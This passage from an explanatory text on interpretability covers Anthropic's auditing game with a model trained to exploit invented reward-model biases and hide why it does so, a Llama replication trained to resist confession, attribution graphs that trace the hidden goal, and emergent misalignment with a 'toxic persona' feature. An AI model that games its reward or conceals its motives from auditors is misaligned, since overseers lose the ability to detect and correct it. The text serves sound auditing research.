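The activations can't contain more information about the cheese than the screen does. A probe measures how easy that information is to extract.

Another attempt looked at weights instead of activations, and failed outright. The idea was to train a network on one reward until it knew its environment well, giving weights $\theta_A$, and then to train it on a different reward, giving $\theta_B$. Since the network had little left to learn about the environment, the change in its weights should mostly reflect its new goal. Reversing the change,

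$$\theta^* = \theta_A - (\theta_B - \theta_A),$$

should then produce a network that *avoids* the second reward. After some retraining to restore its skill, the network showed no such tendency. The second round of training had presumably changed the network's skills along with its goals, and there was no good reason to think that reversing a change in the weights would reverse a goal.

A related hope is to redirect a network's internal search without understanding all of it. If the network has a general search process that takes a target as input, one could find that input and replace the target. The channel 55 edit in the maze solver is a crude version of this, and it only partly works because other cheese circuits and the pull toward the corner remain. In the Sokoban network, the probe for the next target comes closest to such an input, but editing through it changed the player's behavior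 in only 4.6% of cases on average. Editing the routes works much better, but the network usually replaces a bad route with a better one once the editing stops.

These failures don't refute the idea of redirecting the search, which is mainly about far more capable systems that have to pursue many goals with the same machinery. There is little reason for a network that has only played one game to keep its goal in a replaceable form. This difference also makes the partial success in the maze weak evidence that the method would work in a system that does keep its goal in that form.

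## A blind audit of a language model with a hidden objective

The researchers who studied the maze solver and the Sokoban player knew the games, so they had a short list of possible goals before they looked inside. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an investigation that began without such a list. A group of Anthropic researchers, the red team, gave a language model a hidden objective, and four other teams had to find out what was wrong with the model. Researchers call this kind of investigation an alignment audit, and a model with a deliberately planted flaw a model organism.

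### Teaching a model to please its grader

Developers train chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. A second model, the reward model, learns to imitate human ratings, and the chatbot learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Reward models make mistakes. A chatbot with information about those mistakes could exploit them, and the red team wanted a chatbot that does this.

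The team began by making up 52 systematic errors, or biases, of reward models. One was that reward models give recipes a higher score if they contain chocolate, even if the recipe is for an omelette. Others were that they give higher scores to Python code with variable names in an unusual style, or lower scores to medical answers that advise seeing a doctor. The team then generated many documents about these biases in the style of ordinary training text, such as blog posts, academic papers and webinar transcripts. The documents referred to an Oxford study that doesn't exist. The team trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's models, on these documents.

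Training on synthetic documents like these can change a model's behavior without showing it examples of that behavior. Hu, Wright and colleagues had found in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* that documents that merely discuss Claude's tendency to game its reward can strengthen or weaken that tendency. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested in *Believe It or Not* how deeply this kind of training implants facts in a model, and found that it often succeeds, but not always.

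The documents alone did not produce the behavior in Haiku, so the red team added a second phase, using supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to teach the model to exploit 47 of the 52 biases. The resulting model readily admitted that it was seeking a high score, which would have made the audit too easy. The team therefore also trained it never to reveal the reason for its odd behavior, partly by teaching it that reward models penalize such admissions. This made concealment part of the objective of getting a high score.

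### One objective or many habits?

Haiku exploited the five biases that the team left out of the second phase, as well as new ones that the researchers introduced only at test time. This suggests that it had learned an objective rather than 47 separate habits. The five held-out biases have nothing in common with the other 47 except that the model had read that reward models favor all of them, so a model that had learned only 47 habits would have no reason to exploit the other five.

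The model had read about the held-out biases, so one also has to rule out that reading alone made it act on them. This requires comparing the model before and after the second phase, on biases that this phase did not reinforce. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) replicated the experiment with a different model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, and the result depended on the training method. When they trained the model only to imitate high-scoring answers in the second phase, it exploited the trained biases more and the held-out ones less, as one might expect if it were learning habits. (They suspect that their filter let through some examples in which a held-out bias would have applied and the answer didn't follow it.) When they trained it on the contrast between high- and low-scoring answers instead, it exploited both sets of biases more.

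The evidence for a single objective is therefore good, but it is less clear what the objective is. Anthropic describes it as doing whatever reward models rate highly, but Trenton Bricken, who took part in the audit, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the model does whatever AI models are found to do. In his example, which doesn't mention reward models, the model reads that Stanford researchers have discovered that AIs love giving financial advice, and then gives financial advice when somebody asks it about volcanoes.

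The training documents don't separate these descriptions, because they present the behaviors both as ones that reward models prefer and as ones that AI models show. In a later test, the model read news articles that attributed a new preference either to reward models or to somebody else, such as an academic reviewer or a mathematician. Sheshadri and colleagues report that Haiku's tendency to follow the reward model's preference more than the others' grew by 11 percentage points over training. Reward models therefore influence it specifically. But a mathematician isn't an AI, so Bricken's description could also be right.

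### The four teams

The auditors had three days. Three teams got the model's weights and a sample of its training data, while the fourth had only API access, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*. The fourth team could send the model prompts and read its answers but could not examine its internals.

After a period of open-ended investigation, the organizers gave every team one of the 52 behaviors. The teams had to explain its root cause and list whatever else the model did for the same reason. The red team graded the teams on whether they attributed the behavior to systematic errors in reward models and whether they produced the full list of biases.

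Two of the teams specialized in interpretability, and both succeeded. One of them identified the decisive training data after 90 minutes of work by a single researcher. A third team with access to the weights and data also succeeded. The team with only API access did not find the root cause, despite extensive efforts.

All three winning teams found the very small part of the training data that discussed reward model biases. They could then get the list of biases by reading the documents or by asking the model for everything it knew about the subject. Anthropic concludes that access to the data was crucial. That is plausible, but the losing team lacked the weights too, so we can't tell from the game which of the two it needed more. Anthropic also warns against drawing strong conclusions from the relative performance of four teams.

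The objective was unanticipated in the sense that nobody had told the auditors about it, but they did know that the model had some flaw, which real auditors don't know. The game also had no harmless model, so it could not measure how often auditors would accuse one. Anthropic has since run a game that can measure this, in which a human auditor working with an automated agent had to tell three models with a tendency to sabotage from two benign ones.

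### From a feature to the training data

The researcher who needed only 90 minutes started with prompts such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors", rather than with an odd answer. The researcher then went through the SAE features active on these prompts, looking for suspicious ones.

Bricken says the marker that opens the assistant's turn in a conversation is a particularly good place to look. When he and his colleagues listed the most active features at that marker, features for reward model biases were among them. He takes this to mean that the behaviors had become part of the model's identity as an assistant, which would explain why the features are active before the model starts its answer.

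The auditors interpreted a feature by looking up the training passages on which it was most active. For one feature, these passages were about biases of reward models. This step revealed the content of the objective and led them to the documents with the full list. It worked so well because the SAE was trained on text that included the synthetic documents.

The first clue in this audit was a feature, and the search was representation-anchored. But the feature only led the auditors to relevant text. They learned the model's objective by reading what someone had written about it in ordinary English.

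In a follow-up study, when everybody knew the hidden objective, Anthropic also tried starting from an output. The researchers took a recipe for an omelette with chocolate and listed the features that were active while the model wrote it. Many were about cooking, but some represented reward model biases. The researchers switched the bias features off and on and found that they caused the model to include chocolate.

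The omelette experiment connects the objective to the model's behavior, which the 90-minute search had not done. It is a little less conclusive about what the feature represents, because a feature that stood for "things that AI models are known to do", or that merely grouped the 52 behaviors together, could have the same effect on the recipe. The held-out biases are better evidence that the model has a general aim, though they are weaker evidence that this feature is involved in carrying it out.

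### What the SAE added to a search engine

Anthropic's researchers were at first astonished that the feature search worked, because it seemed to have extracted something the model was thinking about and had chosen not to reveal. They then noticed that their prompt and the incriminating documents were both about AI systems behaving in unintended ways, so the SAE might only have matched two texts on a similar subject.

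They tested this with semantic search, which ranks documents by how close they are in meaning to a query. With the sentence about potentially concerning behaviors as the query, semantic search found the documents on reward model biases just as well as the SAE had. So auditors with access to the data did not need an SAE, or even the model, for that search.

Semantic search did worse when the researchers started from the odd behavior. With the omelette recipe as the query, it returned other recipes. The SAE still led the researchers to reward model biases, because the relevant features were active while the model wrote the recipe, even though the recipe doesn't mention those biases. Anthropic concludes that SAEs are more than a sophisticated form of semantic search.

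The comparison is somewhat generous to the SAE, though. An auditor who wonders about chocolate in an omelette could search for "AI models that add chocolate to recipes" instead of using the recipe as the query. This would probably work, since some of the documents describe exactly that behavior. The SAE has a clearer advantage in the causal test, because switching a feature off can show that it affects a given answer, which finding a suspicious document can't do.

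### Getting the model to give itself away

Most of the other techniques use only the model's inputs and outputs. Chatting with the model revealed many quirks but no explanation for them. When the auditors asked why a sushi recipe included chocolate, the model answered that it added depth of flavor. They also had the model rate itself on personality traits, and it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. This score is hard to interpret without knowing how an ordinary model would rate itself.

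The auditors learned more when they wrote the start of the model's answer themselves. They opened it with what looked like a private note about things to leave out, and the model sometimes continued with a reminder not to mention reward models.

Anthropic also used the model's ability to play characters other than the assistant. The red team had trained the model to keep the secret when writing as the assistant, but not when writing as the user. When the model wrote both sides of the conversation, its imaginary user sometimes asked directly about the secret. In another version, the model continued a text about an assistant that puts chocolate in recipes, starting from the words "The root cause of these behaviors is that". The model mentioned reward model biases in 1.2% of samples when it played the user and in 11.4% when it continued the text.

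Even these low rates are useful, because an auditor can easily draw many samples. At 11.4%, an auditor who draws 20 samples has a 91% chance of seeing at least one mention, and at 1.2% the chance is 21%. But the auditor still has to recognize the true explanation among the invented ones. Confessions in particular can be misleading. *Did you lie?* (2026) tested an ordinary Llama model with no planted objective on 22 yes-or-no questions about hidden objectives and similar matters. The model falsely confessed on four of them, including by saying that it had a hidden objective.

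### A replication that keeps the secret better

Anthropic did not release its Haiku model, so in December 2025, Sheshadri and colleagues published a version built on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. They used the same synthetic documents but replaced the reinforcement learning with direct preference optimization, a simpler method that makes the better answer in a pair more likely relative to the worse one. For each prompt, they sampled six answers, counted the biases each one exploited, and paired the two answers with the highest counts with the two with the lowest. They used 46 biases in this phase and held out five.

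Finally, the researchers had Claude generate ways to extract a confession and trained the model to resist them. Before this training, the model would explain that it recommended documentaries and added odds to percentages because of biases in reward models. Afterwards, an automated interrogator got almost no confessions, even when it had been given the secret or could write the beginning of the model's answers.

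| Technique | Anthropic's model | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Questioning the assistant | Many quirks, vague explanations | Almost no confessions |
| Beginning its answer for it | Sometimes reveals that it avoids mentioning reward models | Almost no confessions |
| Having it play the user | 1.2% of samples mention the biases | Near zero |
| Having it continue a text about the assistant | 11.4% of samples mention the biases | Near zero |
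| Semantic search of the training data | Finds the documents from a general query, but not from a recipe | Not tested |
| SAE features | Lead to the biases from a general prompt or from a recipe | One feature linked to the biases, with a broader meaning |

The replication confirmed that the model exploits held-out biases, but two other results were not reproduced. Having the model play other characters no longer revealed anything, probably because the training against confessions was more thorough and generalized to these characters. The new model also hardly distinguished between the preferences of reward models and those of people when reading about them in news articles. The difference increased only slightly, with largely overlapping confidence intervals. This leaves less reason to think that the model pursues high scores in general, beyond the biases it read about in training.

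Sheshadri and colleagues then tried an SAE that the company Goodfire had trained on the original Llama model's activations, using a public dataset of chatbot conversations. They summed each feature's activation at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, across all the preference-training prompts, and examined the 20 features with the highest totals. One feature was active exactly where the model exploited a bias, for instance when it gave a country's population in parentheses or encouraged the user to vote. The feature was also active on the synthetic documents, including their mentions of the Oxford study. This suggests that the model connects its various quirks with what it learned from them about reward models.

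This feature probably would not have helped a blind auditor. In the original Llama model, it is active mainly on technical and scientific text, such as chemistry terms, and only partly on text about machine learning. An auditor who looked up its typical passages might well have moved on. Sheshadri and colleagues knew what they were looking for, and they say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped an auditing team.

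Other researchers have since used the replication as a test case, and it has remained difficult. In *Split Personality Training* (2026), the model admitted to gaming its reward 0% of the time when the researchers questioned it without their method, which gives a model a second, honest personality. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes an add-on that trains models to report behaviors they have learned. In response to 100 general questions, the model reported 16 of the 52 behaviors, including one that nobody had trained directly. But it never stated that it was optimizing for reward model scores, so an auditor who had only these answers would still have to guess what connects the behaviors.

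### Automated auditors

Human auditors can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. An AI agent can start from scratch any number of times, which lets researchers measure how much a tool helps by giving it to some agents and not to others. In July 2025, Anthropic presented three such agents in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. One investigates a model freely, using conversation, data analysis and interpretability tools. (The others build tests for a behavior that a researcher has specified, and hold hundreds of probing conversations in search of anything concerning.)

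The investigator solved the auditing game with the Haiku model in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. When the researchers ran many investigators in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. In a summary for a reading group, Boyer (2025) reports that each investigation took three to eight hours and that the combining agent started from ten reports.

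If ten independent investigations each have a 13% chance of success, at least one will succeed about 75% of the time. The combined agent did considerably worse than that. Independence is a rough assumption, but the gap suggests that even when one investigation finds the right explanation, it is hard to pick it out from nine wrong ones. An auditor in a real case would face the same problem, with nobody to grade the answer.

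The agents' successes depended mainly on interpretability tools and semantic search, and according to Boyer, they seemed to need at least one of the two. This fits the finding that an SAE and a search engine can lead to the same documents. More tellingly, agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the synthetic documents, but failed with one trained without those documents. The SAE's usefulness appears to have come largely from the documents, not only from the model's internals.

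Features did give the agents good leads. In one run, the investigator guessed from active features that the model recommends bottled water too often, then confirmed this by talking to it. Bricken says that an agent came up with the test about financial advice and volcanoes by itself. The overall success rates are probably somewhat inflated, since Anthropic developed and evaluated the agents on the same game.

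### A goal that came with an explanation

Anthropic's model learned its objective from documents that explain the objective. A reader of the study pointed out that if a model acquired a hidden goal during reinforcement learning, there might be no such documents to find. Auditors might then be much less successful.

One of the study's authors largely agreed and thought the documents had plausibly made every technique easier, including those that don't use the training data. A model trained on many accounts of why AI systems add chocolate to recipes can state the reason, whether or not it does so when asked. That may be why its other characters revealed it. The model also mentioned reward model biases in 2.4% of the texts it wrote from an empty prompt. The author called this purely an artifact of the training and expected the rate would have been about zero if the red team had mixed the documents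 into the model's original training data. Other model organisms have a similar problem, since narrow training can leave traces that appear even on unrelated text.

Anthropic can still argue that the documents alone did not produce the objective, since Haiku began to exploit the biases only in the second phase. This supports treating the model as an example of a learned goal, but it doesn't make the goal harder to find. Anthropic concedes that real audits may not have a small set of documents that explains everything, and that its results don't yet show whether interpretability helps auditors in practice.

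However, the setup may be less artificial than it seems. Real training data contains a good deal of text about how AI systems behave and misbehave, and Bricken mentioned that what people write about a model online could shape how it behaves after later training. The relevant text would then probably be spread across many documents, with no complete list of behaviors in any one of them.

Agents equipped with natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into text, later identified the Haiku model's objective without access to its training data, although the model had learned about the 52 biases from documents.

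## Tracing single answers back to a hidden goal

Switching off a feature, as Anthropic's researchers did with the omelette recipe, can show that the feature affects an answer, but not what activates it or which other features it works through. An attribution graph shows these steps by tracing one word of an answer back to the features that contributed to it, then to the earlier features that contributed to those, and so on back to the prompt.

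Anthropic published two papers on the method in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains it, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One case study in the second paper uses the Haiku variant from the blind audit, whose hidden goal is getting high scores from reward models.

### How to build the graph

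A language model has two main kinds of layers. Attention layers move information from one token to another, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process the information at each token. Both read from a running total called the residual stream and add their results to it.

MLP neurons are hard to interpret, so Ameisen and colleagues train a substitute for the MLPs called a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs an activation. Both use only a few features at a time. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token.

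Putting the transcoder in place of all the MLPs gives a replacement model. On its own, it isn't very accurate, because errors build up from layer to layer. For a small 18-layer research model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on only 50% of test prompts. (The test left out tokens that the original model predicted with more than 80% confidence, which made it harder.)

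The researchers therefore build a *local* replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model and record each layer's attention pattern and how strongly the model rescales its activations. They hold these values fixed and add corrections, called error nodes, for whatever the transcoder missed in each MLP's output. The local replacement model then reproduces the original's output exactly, but *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that this holds only for that one input, because the corrections are specific to it. The exact match is therefore not evidence that the features explain the answer.

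With attention fixed, each feature's direct effect on a later one is linear. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}, \qquad w_{s\to t}=\sum_{\ell_s\le \ell<\ell_t}\big(W^{\,\ell_s\to\ell}_{\text{dec},\,s}\big)^{\top} J_{\ell\to t}\; W_{\text{enc},\,t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation, and $W_{\text{dec},s}$ is the vector that the source adds at layer $\ell$. The matrix $J$ carries that vector through the fixed attention to the target's token and layer, and $W_{\text{enc},t}$ is the direction the target responds to. This is the same product of activation and gradient as in the travel assistant example, computed for every pair of nodes. A target's total input is the sum of its incoming edges, and the target activates if that sum exceeds a threshold.

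Suppose a user asks for a good soup ingredient and the model answers "chocolate". A hypothetical graph could have three nodes: a feature for conversations with an assistant, a feature for reward model biases, and the output, which is the score of the word "chocolate".

| Edge | Source activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation → bias | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Bias → "chocolate" | 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
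| Conversation → "chocolate" | 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The bias feature's input is 2.0, above its threshold of, say, 1.5, so its activation is 2.0. Together, the two features contribute 1.6 to the score. If the real score is 2.0, an error node supplies the other 0.4. According to the graph, switching off the bias feature will lower the score by 1.2.

The edges can give wrong predictions for larger changes upstream. If someone halves the conversation feature, the bias feature receives only 1.0 and switches off. The features then contribute 0.2, not the 0.8 one would get by halving every edge. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which is accurate near one point and less accurate farther away.

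Real graphs can have millions of edges even for short prompts, so the researchers keep only the most influential parts. They turn each node's incoming edges into shares that add up to 1, multiply the shares along every path to the output, and add up the paths. If the matrix $N$ holds the shares, the total influence of every node on every other is

$$N + N^2 + N^3 + \dots = (I-N)^{-1} - I$$

In the soup example, the bias feature has a 60% influence on the output. The conversation feature has 80%, of which 20% is direct and 60% goes through the bias feature. The error node has the remaining 20%. Pruning typically removes nine out of ten nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behavior. A person then labels the remaining features by looking at text that activates them, and groups similar ones.

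The finished graph is a hypothesis about the original model, which may compute its answer differently. To test it, the researchers suppress a group of features in the original model and see what changes. They usually push the features to a negative multiple of their original activation, because setting them to zero often has too little effect. The setup almost guarantees that suppressing a feature has the predicted direct effect on the next one, so seeing that effect is weak evidence for the graph. Effects further along are more informative, especially those on the model's answer.

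### A plan nobody expected

Tracing can reveal something that researchers weren't looking for. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues set out to show that Haiku doesn't plan its rhymes. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". They traced back from "rabbit" and found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

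A plan to end a line with "rabbit" is a very short-lived goal, but nobody had to name it in advance, and the graph revealed both its content and where the model formed it. In another example, the user asks Haiku for a calculation involving cos(23423) and suggests that the result is 4. Haiku can't compute the cosine, and the graph shows it working backwards from 4 to an intermediate value that would give that result. This is weaker evidence for output-anchored interpretability than the "rabbit" plan, because Lindsey and colleagues say they had a clear guess about the cosine case beforehand.

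### From odd answers to reward models

The researchers trained a transcoder with 10 million features for the model with the hidden goal. The transcoder's training text included the synthetic documents about reward model biases but no conversations with an assistant. The researchers then traced three of the model's odd answers.

In the first, a user asks for a one-line poem. The model writes one, then adds a second rhyme, starting with "And now", about having written it. The synthetic documents describe this as something reward models rate highly, but the model was never trained to do it. The graph for the word "And" contains several features for reward model biases. Together with features for poetry, they activate features for adding something to a finished text, which make "And now" more likely. Suppressing the bias features lowered the probability of such a rhyme from about 48% to about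 12%.

In the second, a user asks for top law schools, and the model lists them and then abruptly changes the subject. Across 50 samples, it told the user to call 9-1-1 about crimes 42% of the time and to vote 56% of the time. Training had rewarded the advice about voting but not the advice about 9-1-1. The bias features combine with features for law to activate features for phrases such as "by the way", for contacting the authorities, and for voting. Suppressing the bias features reduced the rate of 9-1-1 advice to 6% and of voting advice to 0%.

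The third answer, to a question about the best ingredient for a soup, is the single word "Chocolate". Training had rewarded the model for putting chocolate in recipes. The bias features contribute only weakly. Ordinary cooking features, such as one for herbs, contribute more strongly and now promote "chocolate" directly. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that training produced both the more general mechanism and a habit of mentioning chocolate. Suppressing the bias features was still enough to change the answer to "vegetables".

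The model therefore seems to have a general objective and at least one separate habit. An auditor who traced only the soup answer might have reported a harmless quirk about recipes, because most of the graph supports that description. The rhyme and the 9-1-1 advice lead more clearly to the general objective, perhaps because the model had no chance to learn them as habits. If this is typical, the behaviors that training reinforced most, which may also be the easiest to notice, are poor choices for tracing first.

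### Features first, graphs second

Lindsey and colleagues already knew the hidden goal and had found features for reward model biases before they used these graphs to study how the model uses those features, so the graphs did not uncover the goal. The evidence of what the goal was came from reading the text that activates the features. In ordinary documents, the main bias feature is active almost only where the text mentions the fictional Oxford study or the biases it describes.

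Tracing showed how the goal affects answers. The bias features take their input mainly from features for conversations and AI, and they produce a particular behavior only together with features for the topic. Tracing also revealed the chocolate habit, which no one could have found by reading the bias features' labels.

A blind auditor could probably have found the goal by tracing the rhyme. The main bias feature is in the graph for "And", and an auditor who looked up the feature's typical passages would have read about the Oxford study. But this depends on a transcoder that, like the SAE in the blind audit, was trained on the same synthetic documents as the model. Lindsey and colleagues also identified five other features related to the biases, but the passages that activated these most strongly were harder to interpret. An auditor with only those five might not have found the goal.

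### Active in every conversation

The researchers also gave the model 100 short questions and statements, once as messages to an assistant and once as plain text. The main bias feature was active in all 100 conversations but in only one of the plain texts, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris. The five other features were active in 19 to 100% of the conversations and in at most 3% of the plain texts. Almost none of these prompts were related to reward models. Lindsey and colleagues think training tied the concept of reward model biases to the assistant character, which fits what Bricken reported from the audit.

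Suppressing the bias features changed the model's answers in sensible ways. This makes it less likely that the transcoder's features simply behave oddly on conversations, which it never saw in training.

This finding helps a representation-anchored search more than a trace. Someone with a catalogue of features can compare the same sentences with and without the conversation format and read the labels of the features that differ, without having seen an odd answer or guessed the goal. Lindsey and colleagues suggest examining such features to audit a model's most ingrained characteristics. The auditor would still have to pick out the suspicious ones, because harmless features behave the same way. In ordinary Haiku, for example, features for being unable to answer a question are active by default in conversations.

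An always-active feature is less informative for a trace, because it can't explain why the model brings up 9-1-1 after a question about law schools and chocolate after one about soup. Following its inputs further back leads to features for talking to an assistant, which is true of every answer. If the model gives an ordinary answer, the bias feature may contribute so little that pruning removes it from the graph, even though the goal is still visible in the activations. The catalogue loses this advantage if the goal is dormant in ordinary conversations, because comparing them with plain text wouldn't reveal it.

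### Does the graph describe the real model?

Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs by switching off features one at a time on 20 prompts. The graphs' estimates of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. They also made the same changes to the activations of the original model and the local replacement model. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of around 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. A graph is therefore more reliable for short chains of features than for long ones. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on this test, although they reconstruct the activations better.

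*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) warns that a transcoder may predict an MLP's output accurately through shortcuts or memorization, without using the model's own mechanism. One proposed remedy is to train the transcoder to match the MLP's derivatives as well as its outputs, so that it responds to small changes in the same way. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes how well a transcoder reconstructs each MLP from how well the whole replacement model imitates the original. It argues for the second measure, because a replacement meant to explain behavior should respond to interventions as the original does. It also reports that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise", which raises the question of how much the transcoder adds to the original neurons. In Ameisen and colleagues' own tests, though, transcoders clearly did better than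 neurons.

Published scores vary a lot. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that even the 50% match came from a relatively small model. But *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports a 98.7% match for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The choice of prompts probably explains part of the difference, since Ameisen and colleagues excluded the easiest tokens.

*CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes software for training cross-layer transcoders, reports a replacement score of about 0.8 on GPT-2 and a small Llama model. This score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the prompt and passes through features, rather than starting at an error node. In the soup example, the score would also be 0.8 if the conversation feature gets all its input from the prompt.

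It is unclear how well these results apply to larger models. The biggest transcoder for the 18-layer model had a reconstruction error of about 11.5%, and the one for Haiku had 21.7% despite having three times as many features. A graph can also score well overall and still lack the feature that represents the goal.

### What the graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even in these the graphs capture only a small part of what the model computes.

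The most serious gap is probably attention. Because the method holds attention fixed, the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. When Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph shows that it chose B because something had marked B as correct. It doesn't show how Haiku knew that 1945 was the right year. In the cosine example, the graph likewise shows that Haiku worked backwards from the user's suggestion, but not why it used the suggestion. Lindsey and colleagues guess that features for sycophancy might be involved. If so, the graph leaves out the part of the computation that would reveal the most about the model's goals.

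Error nodes can also hide the cause of an answer. When a user wrote a request for malware in scrambled spelling, the model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the source of the refusal. Transcoders tend to do badly on text unlike their training data, so an auditor who uses strange prompts to provoke strange behavior may get the least readable graphs.

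The graph also omits inactive features by default, even when their inactivity matters. Haiku declines to answer questions about unfamiliar people unless features for familiar names suppress its "can't answer" features. Explaining why it made up an answer therefore requires explaining why the "can't answer" features were inactive. The researchers found these features by comparing a question about Michael Jordan with one about an invented Michael Batkin. This method works if someone already has an idea of which two prompts to compare.

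Each graph also covers only one token of one answer, so establishing a goal means finding the same features in many graphs. This is hard because dictionaries tend to split general concepts into specific ones. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all twelve. A goal could be split in the same way, with a different fragment in each graph. The transcoder's weights connect features independently of any prompt, but many of the strongest connections have no effect because they link features that are never active together.

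### The cost of a graph and the choice of a word

Training the transcoder takes more compute than any other upfront step. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that it would take about 210 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip, for a model with 2 billion parameters. For a model with 9 billion, they estimate about 3,844 hours, with a larger dictionary and more text. *CLT-Forge* reports 17 hours on eight such chips, or 136 chip-hours, for a model with about 1 billion parameters.

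The human work is harder to reduce. Lindsey and colleagues say an experienced person can often spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and get the overall picture in one to two hours, not counting experiments to test it. At one hour per graph and one graph per word, tracing a 300-word answer would take about 300 hours. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) tries to reduce this work by grouping and labeling features automatically. Free tools have made the method available outside Anthropic. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, has published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other organizations.

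If graphs were easier to produce, researchers could trace more answers, but they would still have to choose where to start. In the study of the hidden goal, the researchers knew which answers were odd and could start from the exact word where the model changed the subject. A model that slightly biases its advice in someone's favor might never produce such a word. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would quite likely miss an important computation, so finding nothing suspicious would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe.

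## Harmful training and the persona behind it

Anthropic's red team planted the Haiku model's hidden objective, but in early 2025 other researchers came across misbehavior that nobody had planned. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes training OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests with answers that contained security holes and didn't mention them. As expected, the trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But it also gave harmful answers 20% of the time on a set of questions unrelated to coding, where the original GPT-4o gave none. For example, it claimed that AIs should enslave humans and praised Nazi ideology.

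In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow flaw makes it harmful in unrelated conversations. The rate of harmful responses was about 50% for GPT-4.1.

The misalignment went away when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code, say for educational purposes, although the code was the same. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the misalignment depends on the intent the assistant seems to have. GPT-4o also became misaligned after training on number sequences instead of code. The sequences came from a model instructed to be evil and often included numbers like 666. The model trained on them gave harmful answers most often when a question had the same format as the training examples, so an auditor who asked ordinary questions could have missed most of them.

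### Ranking what training changed

It wasn't clear what insecure code has in common with enslaving humans. At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the link by comparing GPT-4o's activations before and after harmful training. Comparing two versions of a model in this way is called model diffing. They also showed that training on wrong advice in any of eight subjects has the same effect as training on insecure code. When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

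Their catalogue was an SAE with 2.1 million features. They trained it on GPT-4o's base model, the version from before any chat training, because they guessed that the relevant concepts were already there. They then ran the original and the harmful models on 44 prompts that tend to elicit harmful answers, and computed the change in each feature's average activation:

$$\Delta_i = \bar z_i^{\,\text{after}} - \bar z_i^{\,\text{before}}$$

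The researchers kept the 1,000 features with the largest increases and steered the original GPT-4o with each one. They then retested the 40 features that produced the most harmful answers, using the highest steering strength that kept incoherent answers at or below 10%. Ten features remained after this second round, and the researchers read the text that activates each one to find out what it stood for.

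The feature with the strongest effect ranked only tenth by increase. Six of the other nine have to do with sarcasm. One is most active on long satirical passages of bad advice.

### A villain learned from ordinary text

In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), the strongest feature responds to quotes from morally dubious characters, such as a German pilot in the Second World War who laughs about firing on a crowd. In chats, the feature is most active on jailbreaks (prompts that try to get a model to ignore its rules), particularly those that ask the model to play a character with no rules. Steering GPT-4o with the feature made it answer like a comically evil character. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature because they think it represents a whole character rather than a single trait.

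The researchers suggest that the base model learned many characters from its training text, including villains. A villain would give bad advice, so playing one makes the bad advice in the new training data easier to predict. The researchers tested this by steering the original GPT-4o toward the toxic persona without training it. The model got better at predicting the wrong answers in every bad-advice dataset and worse at predicting the right answers in almost all of the good-advice ones. Training can therefore improve the model's predictions of bad advice by strengthening the toxic persona, which also affects its answers on unrelated topics, such as robbing banks.

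But no single feature reproduces the mix of misbehavior in any of the harmful models. Steering with the toxic persona feature makes the model recommend more crimes but doesn't make it get more facts wrong, whereas steering with one of the sarcasm features does. Compared with models trained on subtly wrong advice, those trained on obviously wrong advice give more absurd answers, and a feature for sarcasm in fiction is more active in them.

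### How far steering goes

Steering toward the toxic persona made the original GPT-4o give harmful answers, but OpenAI concedes that the answers were sometimes incoherent or ended abruptly. Steering away from it almost completely removed the misbehavior of the model trained on insecure code, but was less effective for the model trained on bad legal information.

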